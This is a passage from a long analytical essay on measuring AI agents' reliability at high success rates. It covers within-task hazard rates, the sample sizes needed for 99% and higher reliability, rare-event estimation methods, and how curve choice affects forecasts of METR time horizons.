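Repeated runs can narrow down *k*, because two runs of the same task share its hidden difficulty. If the runs are otherwise independent, both succeed with probability *p*². Squaring the formula doubles the exponent, which has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/*k*) times longer. Averaged over all tasks, this gives:

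success on both runs at length *t* = success on one run at length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*

On METR's axis, where each unit is a doubling of task length, the curve for two successes in a row is the single-run curve shifted 1/*k* units toward shorter tasks. The shift is one doubling if the hazard is constant (*k* = 1), half a doubling if *k* = 2, and more than one doubling if the hazard falls (*k* < 1).

The invented agent completes 64% of five-hour tasks on a single run. If its hazard were constant, it would succeed twice in a row on 50% of them. That figure would be 57% with a *k* of 2 and 48% with the lowest *k* its curve allows. Because 50% and 48% are so close, it would take a lot of data to tell a constant hazard from a slightly falling one.

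Agreement between runs can be evidence of a rising hazard. If runs of the same task nearly always agree, tasks must differ greatly in difficulty. These differences alone would make success fall off very gradually with task length. If the observed success rate falls more steeply than that, the hazard within each task must be rising.

Merlet Echavarría's comparison of single runs with four straight successes can be read the same way. With a constant hazard, the four-run horizon would be four times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which corresponds to a *k* of about 1.6.

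### The same steps in a longer task

This *k* describes what happens within a task only under what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, which is that the early steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. For example, the first hour of a ten-hour project must carry the same risk of failure as a one-hour project. METR's data cannot confirm this, because each task has only one length. The data usually can't refute it either, because as long as success falls with length, one can draw a single survival curve through the results, as if every short task were the start of a longer one.

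Zhao therefore built tasks for which this is literally true. The AI model receives a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step, it must multiply the current number by the next entry in one list, add the next entry in the other, and report the result. A 24-step task is exactly the first half of a 48-step task.

Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, attempted 100 of these problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs (697 of 800) when the task had 24 steps, but got the same steps right in only 72% (573 of 800) when the task had 48. Further experiments with new problems gave drops of 9.5 to 14 percentage points. At the model's recommended settings, the extra failures were concentrated just before the end of the shorter task. The failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when they were the last steps and 13.4% when the task continued to step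 48.

Tasks of 48 steps were so easy for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that Zhao compared tasks of 48 and 96 steps. The model's success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the 96-step task than in the 48-step task. Some runs on the 96-step task produced no readable answer, but even if all of those runs had been correct through the first 48 steps, the drop would still be at least 22.8 points.

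Most of Qwen3-8B's drop in accuracy came from the longer lists in the prompt. They added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads), yet they lowered accuracy even when the model had to report just the first 24 values. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the drop. A longer software project may likewise require an agent to read more files before it writes any code, but nobody has tested whether that makes the early steps harder.

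The prefix assumption therefore fails here, which distorts the estimate of *k*. If early steps are harder in longer tasks, success falls faster with task length than the hazard within any one run would imply, so the estimate is too high. At one setting, Zhao estimated *k* at 5.2 by comparing tasks of different lengths and at 3.6 by following the same runs from step to step.

The hazard still rose within runs. In the first experiment, the share of fully correct 48-step runs was about 50 percentage points lower than the first 24 steps would predict under a constant hazard. When Zhao posed steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, errors returned to the level of a short task. Splitting the task therefore helped, contrary to what a falling hazard would predict, though someone would have to verify the intermediate value. These were small models doing arithmetic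 without tools, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about leading agents.

### Does the hazard rise in METR's tasks?

Zhao also applied the two-run method to METR's data. For the agents with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, the estimates of *k* ranged from 1.3 to 4.1. On the enlarged suite, *k* was 2.2 for GPT-5 (95% interval 1.3 to 3.8) and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 (1.1 to 3.4). Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the agents' risk of failure is higher late in a task than early on.

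The table gives the number of these agents whose whole interval lies above 1, out of those that Zhao could test.

| Data used | Older suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks and runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people had timed | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated lengths | not available | 0 of 6 |

Dropping the single-step questions changed nothing, but the result for the enlarged suite disappeared when the timed and estimated tasks were analysed separately. Splitting the data widens the intervals, which could explain part of this. The two groups might also differ in ways that make the hazard appear to rise when they are combined.

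The estimates rely on the prefix assumption and also assume that runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed, that the spread of hidden difficulty is the same at every length, and that the success curve is log-logistic. If runs agreed for a reason other than difficulty, such as a server problem that affected a whole batch, the estimate of *k* would be too high. Zhao's experiments suggest that the prefix assumption may also inflate it. Random errors in the human times would lower it, and a rough correction for them strengthened the apparent rise.

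The safest conclusion is that METR's data do not support the claim that agents become less likely to fail as they work. No agent's whole interval lay in the range of a falling hazard in any of Zhao's main analyses. The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker, because without the prefix assumption, a *k* of 2 means only that the difficulty of a task for an agent grows faster than the time it takes a person.

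### Following individual runs

Researchers can avoid this problem by checking each step of a run, although a step is a different unit from a minute of human work. Sinha and colleagues gave AI models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models needed no plan or outside knowledge, so any failure was in carrying out simple instructions.

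Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had more likely than not made a mistake. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. When Sinha and colleagues inserted more wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 got worse, so the decline was partly a reaction to the models' own past errors. Past errors did not have this effect on versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering. GPT-5, which also reasons first, could process 2,176 steps in a single response with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. A rising hazard found in models that answer immediately may therefore not apply to current agents. The test also counts any mistake as a failure, even one that the model later corrects.

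*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* also found acceleration. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Yet for most of the same models and tasks, geometric decay, which assumes a constant hazard, best described how success varied with task length. The pattern across task lengths can therefore differ from the pattern within a run, as in Zhao's experiments. These tasks were also synthetic, such as keeping account balances or editing strings of letters, and the models were mostly small or old.

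In real work, agents can also recover from errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. Some of this gap probably exists because agents make more mistakes of every kind on hard tasks, rather than because one error leads to the next.

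Late mistakes are also more likely to be consequences of earlier ones. The share of mistakes that were new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Errors can therefore become more common towards the end of a run even if the hazard does not rise, because many of those runs had already gone wrong.

How often agents recover from mistakes depends heavily on the task. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time. Neither group fits a simple chain model, in which any failed step ruins the task.

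It also doesn't describe the terminal tasks in *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026, with a different lead author named Zhao), where 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. The failed runs seem at first to support the idea that the start of a run is especially dangerous. Their decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the median failed run had 27 steps, so the error typically came about a quarter of the way through. If the hazard were constant and the overall failure rate were the same, it would come a little over a third of the way through.

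However, decisive errors would look early even if the hazard never fell, because hard tasks tend to go wrong sooner and failed runs often continue long after the error. For instance, agents that tried to repair the wrong problem continued for a median of 21 more steps after the point of no return. The same caution applies to the finding in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) that, in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, faults entered at a median of 18% of the way through. A hazard also has to be calculated from all the runs still at risk, and a sample of failures leaves out the successful ones.

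*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that success falls faster with task length than a constant hazard predicts, but its results for one model show the opposite when length is measured in human time. It covers ten open-weight models and 396 tasks in four length bands. The model, Qwen3 30B, completed 76% of short tasks and 22% of long ones. The paper's prediction of 33% for long tasks assumes that they are about four times as long as the short ones. In human time they are at least six times as long, since the short tasks take up to 5 minutes and the long ones take 30 to 120. With that ratio, a constant hazard predicts 19% or less, which is below the observed 22%. Success also falls more slowly than a constant hazard predicts in METR's data.

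They found that the share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on tasks of two hours or more. This rise would be expected if the prefix assumption failed in agent work, but the long tasks also began with different subtasks, which could also explain it.

### Why the tail depends on the mix of tasks

Even a perfect measurement of *k* would not determine the 99% horizon. If the invented agent's success curve is log-logistic, its 99% horizon is 2.9 minutes whether its hazard is constant or rises steeply within each task. The average success rate on short tasks also depends on how difficulty is distributed, which is a property of the tasks as much as of the agent. Knowing *k* would still help a user decide whether to divide up a long task or insert a checkpoint.

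The mixture of easy and hard tasks has the same 50% and 80% horizons as the log-logistic and Weibull curves, but different tails.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Success at 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of task | 4.3 min | 26 s | 0.7% |
| Log-logistic | 2.9 min | 12 s | 12% |
| Weibull | 1.5 min | 3 s | 3% |

On very short tasks, the hard fifth of the mixture causes almost three-quarters of all failures, so the hardest tasks largely determine the reliability tail. The easiest tasks determine the long-task tail, because practically every success at 100 hours is on an easy task.

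A few very hard tasks can change the reliability tail while barely changing the middle of the curve. Suppose one task in a hundred, or about two in a suite the size of METR's, has a half-life of one minute, and the rest follow the mixture above. The 50% horizon falls from 10 hours to 9.8 and the 80% horizon from 2 hours to 1 hour 53 minutes, but the 99% horizon falls from 4.3 minutes to 1.5.

Knowing the mechanism can still help us predict the far end of the tail. If the hazard is constant within each task and bounded across tasks, each extra nine of reliability eventually shortens the horizon about tenfold, as it does on the exponential curve and in the mixture. On the agent's log-logistic curve, each extra nine shortens it by a factor of about 14.5. Constant hazards could produce that curve at every length only if the tasks included ever rarer and harder ones, making the average hazard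 infinite. A real set of tasks would depart from the curve at some length, but we can't work out which from the mechanism alone.

The mix also differs between kinds of work. Khanal and colleagues found that the average share of a software task that agents completed fell from 90% on the shortest tasks to 44% on the longest, while for document processing it fell only from 74% to 71%. Documents that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while software work of the same length needs 15 to 25. An agent with a single 50% horizon across both kinds of work could therefore have very different 99% horizons for programming and for invoice processing.

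## How much data does a tail estimate need?

Testers can measure an agent's failure rate without choosing a curve by giving it many tasks of about the same length and counting how many it fails. At 99% success, however, failures are so rare that testers need hundreds of tasks to get a useful estimate, and they need ten times as many for each extra nine of reliability.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose an agent passes every one of *n* independent tasks. An agent whose true success rate is *p* would do this with probability *p*^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is above *p*, the tester needs enough tasks that an agent at *p* would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect record:

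*p*^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*p*)

For 99% success, the formula gives 298.1, so the test needs 299 tasks. Dividing three by the failure rate gives a good approximation, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(*p*) is close to minus the failure rate when *p* is near 1.

A failure doesn't have to end the test, but it makes the test longer.

| Success rate to show | Tasks, no failures | Tasks, one failure | Tasks, two failures |
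|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

*CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns AI policies in simulated environments, gives a similar progression for a lower standard. Showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5% takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail.

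The tester has to choose a column in advance. Someone who plans for 299 tasks, sees one failure and then continues to 473 has given the agent two chances to pass. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 99% would pass this procedure 7.6% of the time, not 5%.

Good agents also often fail the zero-failure test. An agent that fails on 1 in 200 tasks, half the allowed rate, has a 22% chance of passing 299 in a row. To have an 80% chance of showing that its failure rate is below the limit, it needs a test of about 1,900 tasks, with up to 12 failures allowed.

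### Three hundred tasks in every band

In METR's clarifications of January 2026, Kwa estimated that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. He didn't derive the figure, but it matches the zero-failure rule. He wanted the tasks to be diverse and realistic because a narrow set could easily omit the kind of task that an agent fails in actual use. The tasks would also need far less than 1% label noise.

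Even 300 tasks give only a rough estimate. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would typically fail three of them, giving a 95% confidence interval of 97.1% to 99.8%. For the invented agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, that interval corresponds to a roughly twentyfold range of task lengths on the log-logistic curve. Results from neighbouring bands would narrow the range, but using them requires fitting a curve.

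The bands can't be very wide either, because the failure rate changes within them. On the same curve, it more than triples when tasks get four times longer. METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours, which is about nine fourfold bands. At 300 tasks per band, testers would need 2,700 tasks, 12 times as many as the suite has. They could skip the bands far from the 99% horizon if they knew roughly where it was, but the curves give different estimates of it.

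If an agent passed all 228 of METR's tasks, and the tasks were independent, this would establish only that its overall success rate on tasks like these is at least 98.7%. Passing all 66 single-step questions would establish a rate of at least 95.6% on such questions, and passing all 31 tasks of eight hours or more would establish at least 91% on tasks of that length. Even these figures are too high, because an agent that fails one task tends to fail related ones. Counting the five families of single-step questions as five independent tests would lower the 95.6% to 55%.

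Timing people on enough tasks would be a large project. Suppose METR wanted times from three successful human attempts at each of 300 tasks that take one to two hours. About half of the human attempts on its longer tasks failed, so it would need about 1,800 attempts of roughly 1.4 hours each, or 2,500 hours of work. The 2025 paper used about that many hours of human work for its whole suite. For tasks of 8 to 16 hours, the total would be around 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person.

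Kwa said that building and timing tasks were both very expensive, and that the team had done the least work needed for a sufficiently robust result. That was enough for the growth trend, which depends little on any one agent's horizon. New tasks also help in estimating a single agent's horizon. METR's January 2026 revision increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

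### Telling two curves apart

Choosing between two curves takes more data when they disagree only about rare failures. Suppose one group of tasks has a failure rate of *f*₁ and another has a rate of *f*₂. The usual formula for the number of tasks needed in each group is:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) + *f*₂(1 − *f*₂)] / (*f*₁ − *f*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For failure rates of 0.1% and 0.01%, *n* is about 10,600. Raising the chance of detection to 90% increases *n* to about 14,300.

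Hamilton compared the Weibull and log-logistic fits in January 2026 and estimated that telling them apart would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. He gives the failure rate as 0.01% under both curves, which would leave no difference to detect. One of the two figures is presumably a misprint for 0.1%, since the formula then gives numbers in his range. If he had meant 0.01% and 0.02%, the formula would give about 235,000 tasks.

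A tester choosing between two definite predictions for one agent needs only one group. In 4,700 tasks, an agent that fails 0.1% of the time would have about five failures, and one that fails 0.01% of the time would usually have none. If the tester chose the lower rate when there was at most one failure and the higher rate otherwise, the choice would be wrong 5% of the time when the true rate was 0.1% and 8% of the time when it was 0.01%.

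The two curves for the invented agent are closer together. On one-minute tasks, the log-logistic predicts 0.40% failures and the Weibull 0.76%. Telling them apart with the same risks of error, 5% and 20%, would take about 2,400 tasks. One person could time them all in 40 hours, so most of the effort for tasks this short would go into writing 2,400 that really differ from one another and scoring them almost perfectly.

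Estimating the long-task tail takes far fewer tasks. At 100 hours, the same curves predict 12% and 3% success, and about 57 tasks would be enough to distinguish them. But one successful human attempt at each task would take 5,700 hours in total. The result would also be little help in predicting success on short tasks unless one of the two formulas were right. For example, the previous section's mixture of easy and hard tasks has a lower success rate than the Weibull at 100 hours, but its 99% horizon is nearly three times as long.

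### Why reruns do not replace new tasks

Running an agent again is much cheaper than writing another task and timing people on it. It also adds much less information, because runs of the same task tend to end the same way. If the correlation between them is ρ, then *k* runs of one task give an average success rate as precise as this number of runs on different tasks:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.8, eight runs provide as much information as 1.2 independent runs. Repeating the task more often can never raise that number above 1/ρ, which is 1.25. At a correlation of 0.6, close to the value calculated earlier from METR's data, six runs of each of the 228 tasks (1,368 runs in total) provide as much information as about 340 independent runs.

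The correlation can be even higher in the reliability tail. In Kelly and colleagues' test of very easy questions, GPT-6.2 Astra failed nearly the same set of questions on every try. Its results imply a correlation above 0.9, so repeating questions made the estimate of the model's average failure rate almost no more precise.

Reruns can make a zero-failure test misleading. Suppose an agent fails 1% of tasks every time and always passes the rest. A tester who gives it 299 different tasks has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Another tester, who runs 37 tasks eight times each for 296 runs in total, has a 69% chance of seeing no failures and might conclude that the agent is more than 99% reliable.

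A company that wants to automate one fixed task, by contrast, needs repeated runs of that task. To estimate how often an agent gets this month's payroll wrong, it should run that payroll 299 times rather than test the agent on 299 unrelated tasks. But next month's payroll may include a new kind of employee or deduction, in which case the company also needs varied test cases.

### Short tasks and pieces of long ones

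Short questions are easy to collect by the thousand. Kwa considers METR's single-step questions lower in quality than some existing easy benchmarks, such as the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, so a larger and better set would be feasible. But it would measure reliability only on short questions, and would not show whether an agent forgets a requirement an hour into a job.

Suppose an agent answers 99.9% of half-minute questions correctly. If a 30-minute task were 60 such questions in a row, and one mistake ruined it, the agent would complete the task 94% of the time. The true figure could be lower if each step is harder inside a long task, as it was in Zhao's arithmetic experiments, or higher if the agent notices its mistakes and corrects them. Even three thousand correct answers to short questions would not show whether either of these happens in long tasks.

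A tester can also cut a long task into pieces and test each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses this method for dangerous tasks that developers hope an agent cannot do. The tester prepares the state of the work at each milestone, starts the agent from there and records whether it reaches the next one.

In that setting, the method needs much less data. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent completes a task at most 1% of the time would take 299 failed attempts at the whole task. If a full attempt allows one try at each of four milestones, their formula requires only eight failed milestone attempts, two at each. To complete the task more than 1% of the time, the agent would have to pass the average milestone more than about 32% of the time, so it would probably pass at least one of the eight attempts.

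Success is harder to rule out when an agent can keep trying, especially if it keeps its progress. Ten failures at each of four milestones are enough to conclude, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in up to 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the same conclusion holds for only up to 10 attempts.

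These figures assume that the agent's chance of success from a prepared state is at least as high as from any state it reaches in deployment, whatever happened before. The tests can't check this assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a simple case where it fails. Suppose a hidden factor makes either every attempt in a campaign succeed or every attempt fail, and it is favourable 10% of the time. In separate tests, each of two milestones has a 10% success rate. Multiplying these rates predicts a 1% success rate for the whole task, but the true rate is 10%.

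Splitting a task into parts does not reduce the testing needed to show high reliability. To show 99% success on a four-part task, the agent has to pass each part 299 times without a failure, because the chance of a perfect record is the product of the four success rates, raised to the power 299. This takes as much work as running 299 whole tasks, and the tester also has to assume that the parts are independent.

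### What other fields learned

The same arithmetic applies to aircraft software, which is commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a system runs for *t* hours without failure, an observer with no prior knowledge can give it only an even chance of running another *t* hours without failure. Similarly, an agent that has passed 299 tasks in a row has about an even chance of passing all of the next 299.

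In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli worked out how long the tests would take. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

They also considered extrapolating the decline in a program's failure rate as engineers remove bugs. In one data set, the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line with each bug removed. For one program, the line reached the required failure rate after 23 bugs. But even if the trend held that far, finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years.

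The zero-failure rule also indicates how many miles of road tests self-driving cars need, a question Kalra and Paddock (2016) study in *Driving to safety*. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about their work at the research organisation RAND, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

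Toxicologists have had to choose between curves, as researchers do with METR's data. Toxicologists give animals doses high enough to cause tumours in a measurable share of them, but regulators want to know which dose carries a risk of about one in a million. Several standard curves, including the log-logistic and the Weibull, could fit the same animal data about equally well yet give safe doses that differed by orders of magnitude. Similarly, the horizons from the invented agent's two curves differ by a factor of two at a failure rate of 1% and by a factor of 21 at one in a million.

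### Extrapolating from near misses

A tester learns from a pass only that the agent didn't fail, not how close it came. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a finer measure in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they estimated the probability *p* that an AI model would respond with some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They then forecast how high *p* would be for the worst queries in a much larger set.

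The method has three steps:

1. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each one to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the worst in 100,000.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and a straight line is a good approximation for one of them.

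Jones and colleagues also estimated the tail by fitting a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest ones. When they forecast the share of queries above a high threshold, the bell curve was wrong by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000 on average, compared with a factor of six or seven for the line through the top ten scores.

The forecasts were less accurate for the single worst query. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the bell curve. But 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have included some very large misses. A factor of ten is one nine of reliability, the difference between 99% and 99.9%.

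*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) states the two assumptions behind the forecast. The line must stay straight as far as the rarest queries, and the test set must contain the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the actual value for 2,050 other prompts.

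The second assumption is more worrying for agents. In the previous section's example, one very hard task in a hundred cut the 99% horizon by about two-thirds, and a test of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of containing no such task. Extrapolating from the other tasks cannot account for a kind of task the tester has never seen. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures are predictable from common inputs. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60.

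METR's data include only six runs per task, which is too few for this method. A tester can't distinguish a 1% chance of failure from a 0.01% chance with six runs. In their most realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each query to estimate its probability. Many AI models produce a response in seconds, but 100 runs of a task that lasts hours would be expensive. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and kept the type of query the same.

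### Making failures more common

In importance sampling, the tester draws more cases of the types the system is likely to fail on, then gives each failure on those cases less weight.

Suppose 1% of a company's tasks are hard, and an agent fails half of the hard tasks and none of the others. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%. Measuring this rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 5,000 randomly chosen tasks. About 75 tasks are enough if half of them are hard and each hard failure is given a weight of 1/50 to correct for the extra hard tasks. But the tester has to know in advance which tasks are hard. If the agent also failed 1% of the ordinary tasks, the true failure rate would be about three times as high, but the 75-task test would include only about 37 ordinary tasks and would probably miss these failures.

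Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this approach on very small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated the probability that a random input would make the model choose a particular next token, for tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true values by running about 4 billion random inputs, then limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

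Two forms of importance sampling searched for inputs that would produce the token. Two other methods, called activation extrapolation, fitted a distribution to the model's internal values or output scores and extended it into the tail. Both approaches were more accurate than random sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. The simplest extrapolation method, which only barely beat random sampling, assumed a bell curve, much like the weaker forecast in Jones and colleagues' study.

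Before scoring each method's estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated the smallest probabilities as zero because it found no input that triggered the token. The better of the two extrapolation methods overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

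One method breaks a rare event into stages that are each common enough to measure. A one-in-a-million event might become six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. This method had less bias than an older extrapolation method, but its errors varied more from token to token. It scored better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, and often worse when underestimates were penalized much more. A safety team might reasonably prefer the extrapolation method because it errs on the high side.

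Newer methods handle whole responses instead of single tokens. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman et al., 2026) combines ways of generating rare responses with estimates of their probability and error. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) uses a model's internal signals to find partial responses that seem to be heading towards a failure, and devotes more of the sampling to continuing them.

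In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) study failures that developers have made rare by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). In one case, they trained a small model to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs of this model typically contained no failures.

Their method reverses the effect of the fine-tuning, then pushes further in the same direction until the model fails often. In the password case, 124 of 1,024 runs failed at the chosen setting. They use those failures to calculate how quickly the failure rate changes with the setting, and extrapolate back to the real model. They make a second estimate by reweighting the same failures, as in importance sampling. Across 41 targets, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.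 About 1,000 checked runs were enough to estimate failure rates as low as one in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of runs to measure directly.

This is much better than anyone has done with METR's success curves, but the problem is narrower. Reichherzer and colleagues know which failure they are looking for and have the model's token probabilities before and after fine-tuning. They also measure how often the model fails on given prompts. Their method therefore makes reruns far more efficient, but it doesn't reduce the number of different tasks needed to find which ones an agent can't do.

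### Pooling results across agents

The remaining shortcut is to combine results from many agents, as Barry did with the shared slope. This assumes that the same curve, shifted for each agent, fits all of them. The shared slope predicted held-out results well, but Barry's test included very little data on rare failures.

Pooling adds runs without adding tasks. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this matters for software written by independent teams because an input that makes one program fail is probably hard, so the other programs are more likely to fail on it too. In the experiments they cite, combining several programs improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. AI models also share hard cases, as Kelly and colleagues' questions showed.

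By the formula for reruns, if results from different agents on the same task had a correlation of 0.3, 14 agents would provide less information than three independent runs of that task. The same correlation helps with comparisons between agents, as Kwa notes, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every agent's score. Determining which of two agents is more reliable can therefore take much less pooled data than determining whether either has reached 99% reliability.

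## How much do long-horizon forecasts depend on the fitting method?

Forecasters plot each agent's time horizon against its release date, fit a trend and extend it to some target, such as tasks that take a person a month. The forecast date depends on the latest horizon and on how fast horizons grow. The fitting method can change the estimated horizons several-fold while hardly changing their growth rate. The growth rate matters more for distant targets, and a wide range of growth curves fit the past data.

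### A fixed delay for each success level

If every agent's success curve has the same slope, the 99% horizon reaches any given length a fixed time after the 50% horizon does:

lag = doubling time × log₂(50% horizon / 99% horizon)

On the exponential curve, the lag is 6.1 doublings, which gave Ord's estimate of about four years when horizons doubled every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which cuts the lag roughly in half. The table gives the lag in months at that pace for three typical curves.

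| Curve | 80% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6 | 14 | 22 | 34 |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 7 | 15 | 24 | 36 |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 10 | 23 | 37 | 57 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 12 months on the first two curves and 20 on the Weibull.

The invented agent's two curves share an 80% horizon and give delays of 28 and 31 months, so the 13-month gap between the log-logistic and the Weibull at 99% shrinks to three months. For Claude Opus 4.6, Barry's fits imply delays from 29 months (log-logistic with a shared slope) to 44 months (Weibull). After he corrects for errors in task lengths, the range narrows to 28–33 months.

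An error of a given factor in the estimated horizon shifts a forecast less when horizons grow faster. A tenfold error shifted a forecast by 23 months when horizons doubled every seven months, but shifts it by 12 months at the current pace.

### If slopes change over time

The delay is constant only if the slopes stay constant. The doubling times in METR's 2025 paper, 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 for the 80% horizon, suggest that slopes were not changing much. But on a log-logistic curve, the gap between the growth rates of the 50% and 99% horizons is about 3.3 times the gap between those of the 50% and 80% horizons. Taken literally, METR's figures imply that the 99% horizon doubled every 197 days. If the 80% horizon had doubled every 215 days, about 5% slower, the 99% horizon would have doubled every 236 days.

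A gradual change in β can therefore be easy to miss at 80% and still matter in the tail. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months while β falls from 0.86 to 0.75 over a year. The 80% horizon then doubles every 4.0 months and the 99% horizon every 5.5 months. If β instead rises to 1, the 99% horizon doubles every 2.7 months. Zhao's slopes for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are 0.79 and 1.01, a larger gap than either of these changes, though much of it may be noise.

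### METR's November 2026 update

The doubling time of 3.6 months comes from an update in which METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for publicly available AI models, compared with a best horizon of about one hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the newer agents usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

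AI models did worse on tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, but this is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. A trend measured on checkable tasks may therefore be of little use for predicting when agents will be able to choose a good research direction.

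Going from one hour to 27 in about 20 months is one doubling every 4.2 months, somewhat slower than one every 3.6 months. The comparison mixes two sets of tasks, and harder tasks in the second set would lower the 27-hour figure, so the two rates don't necessarily conflict.

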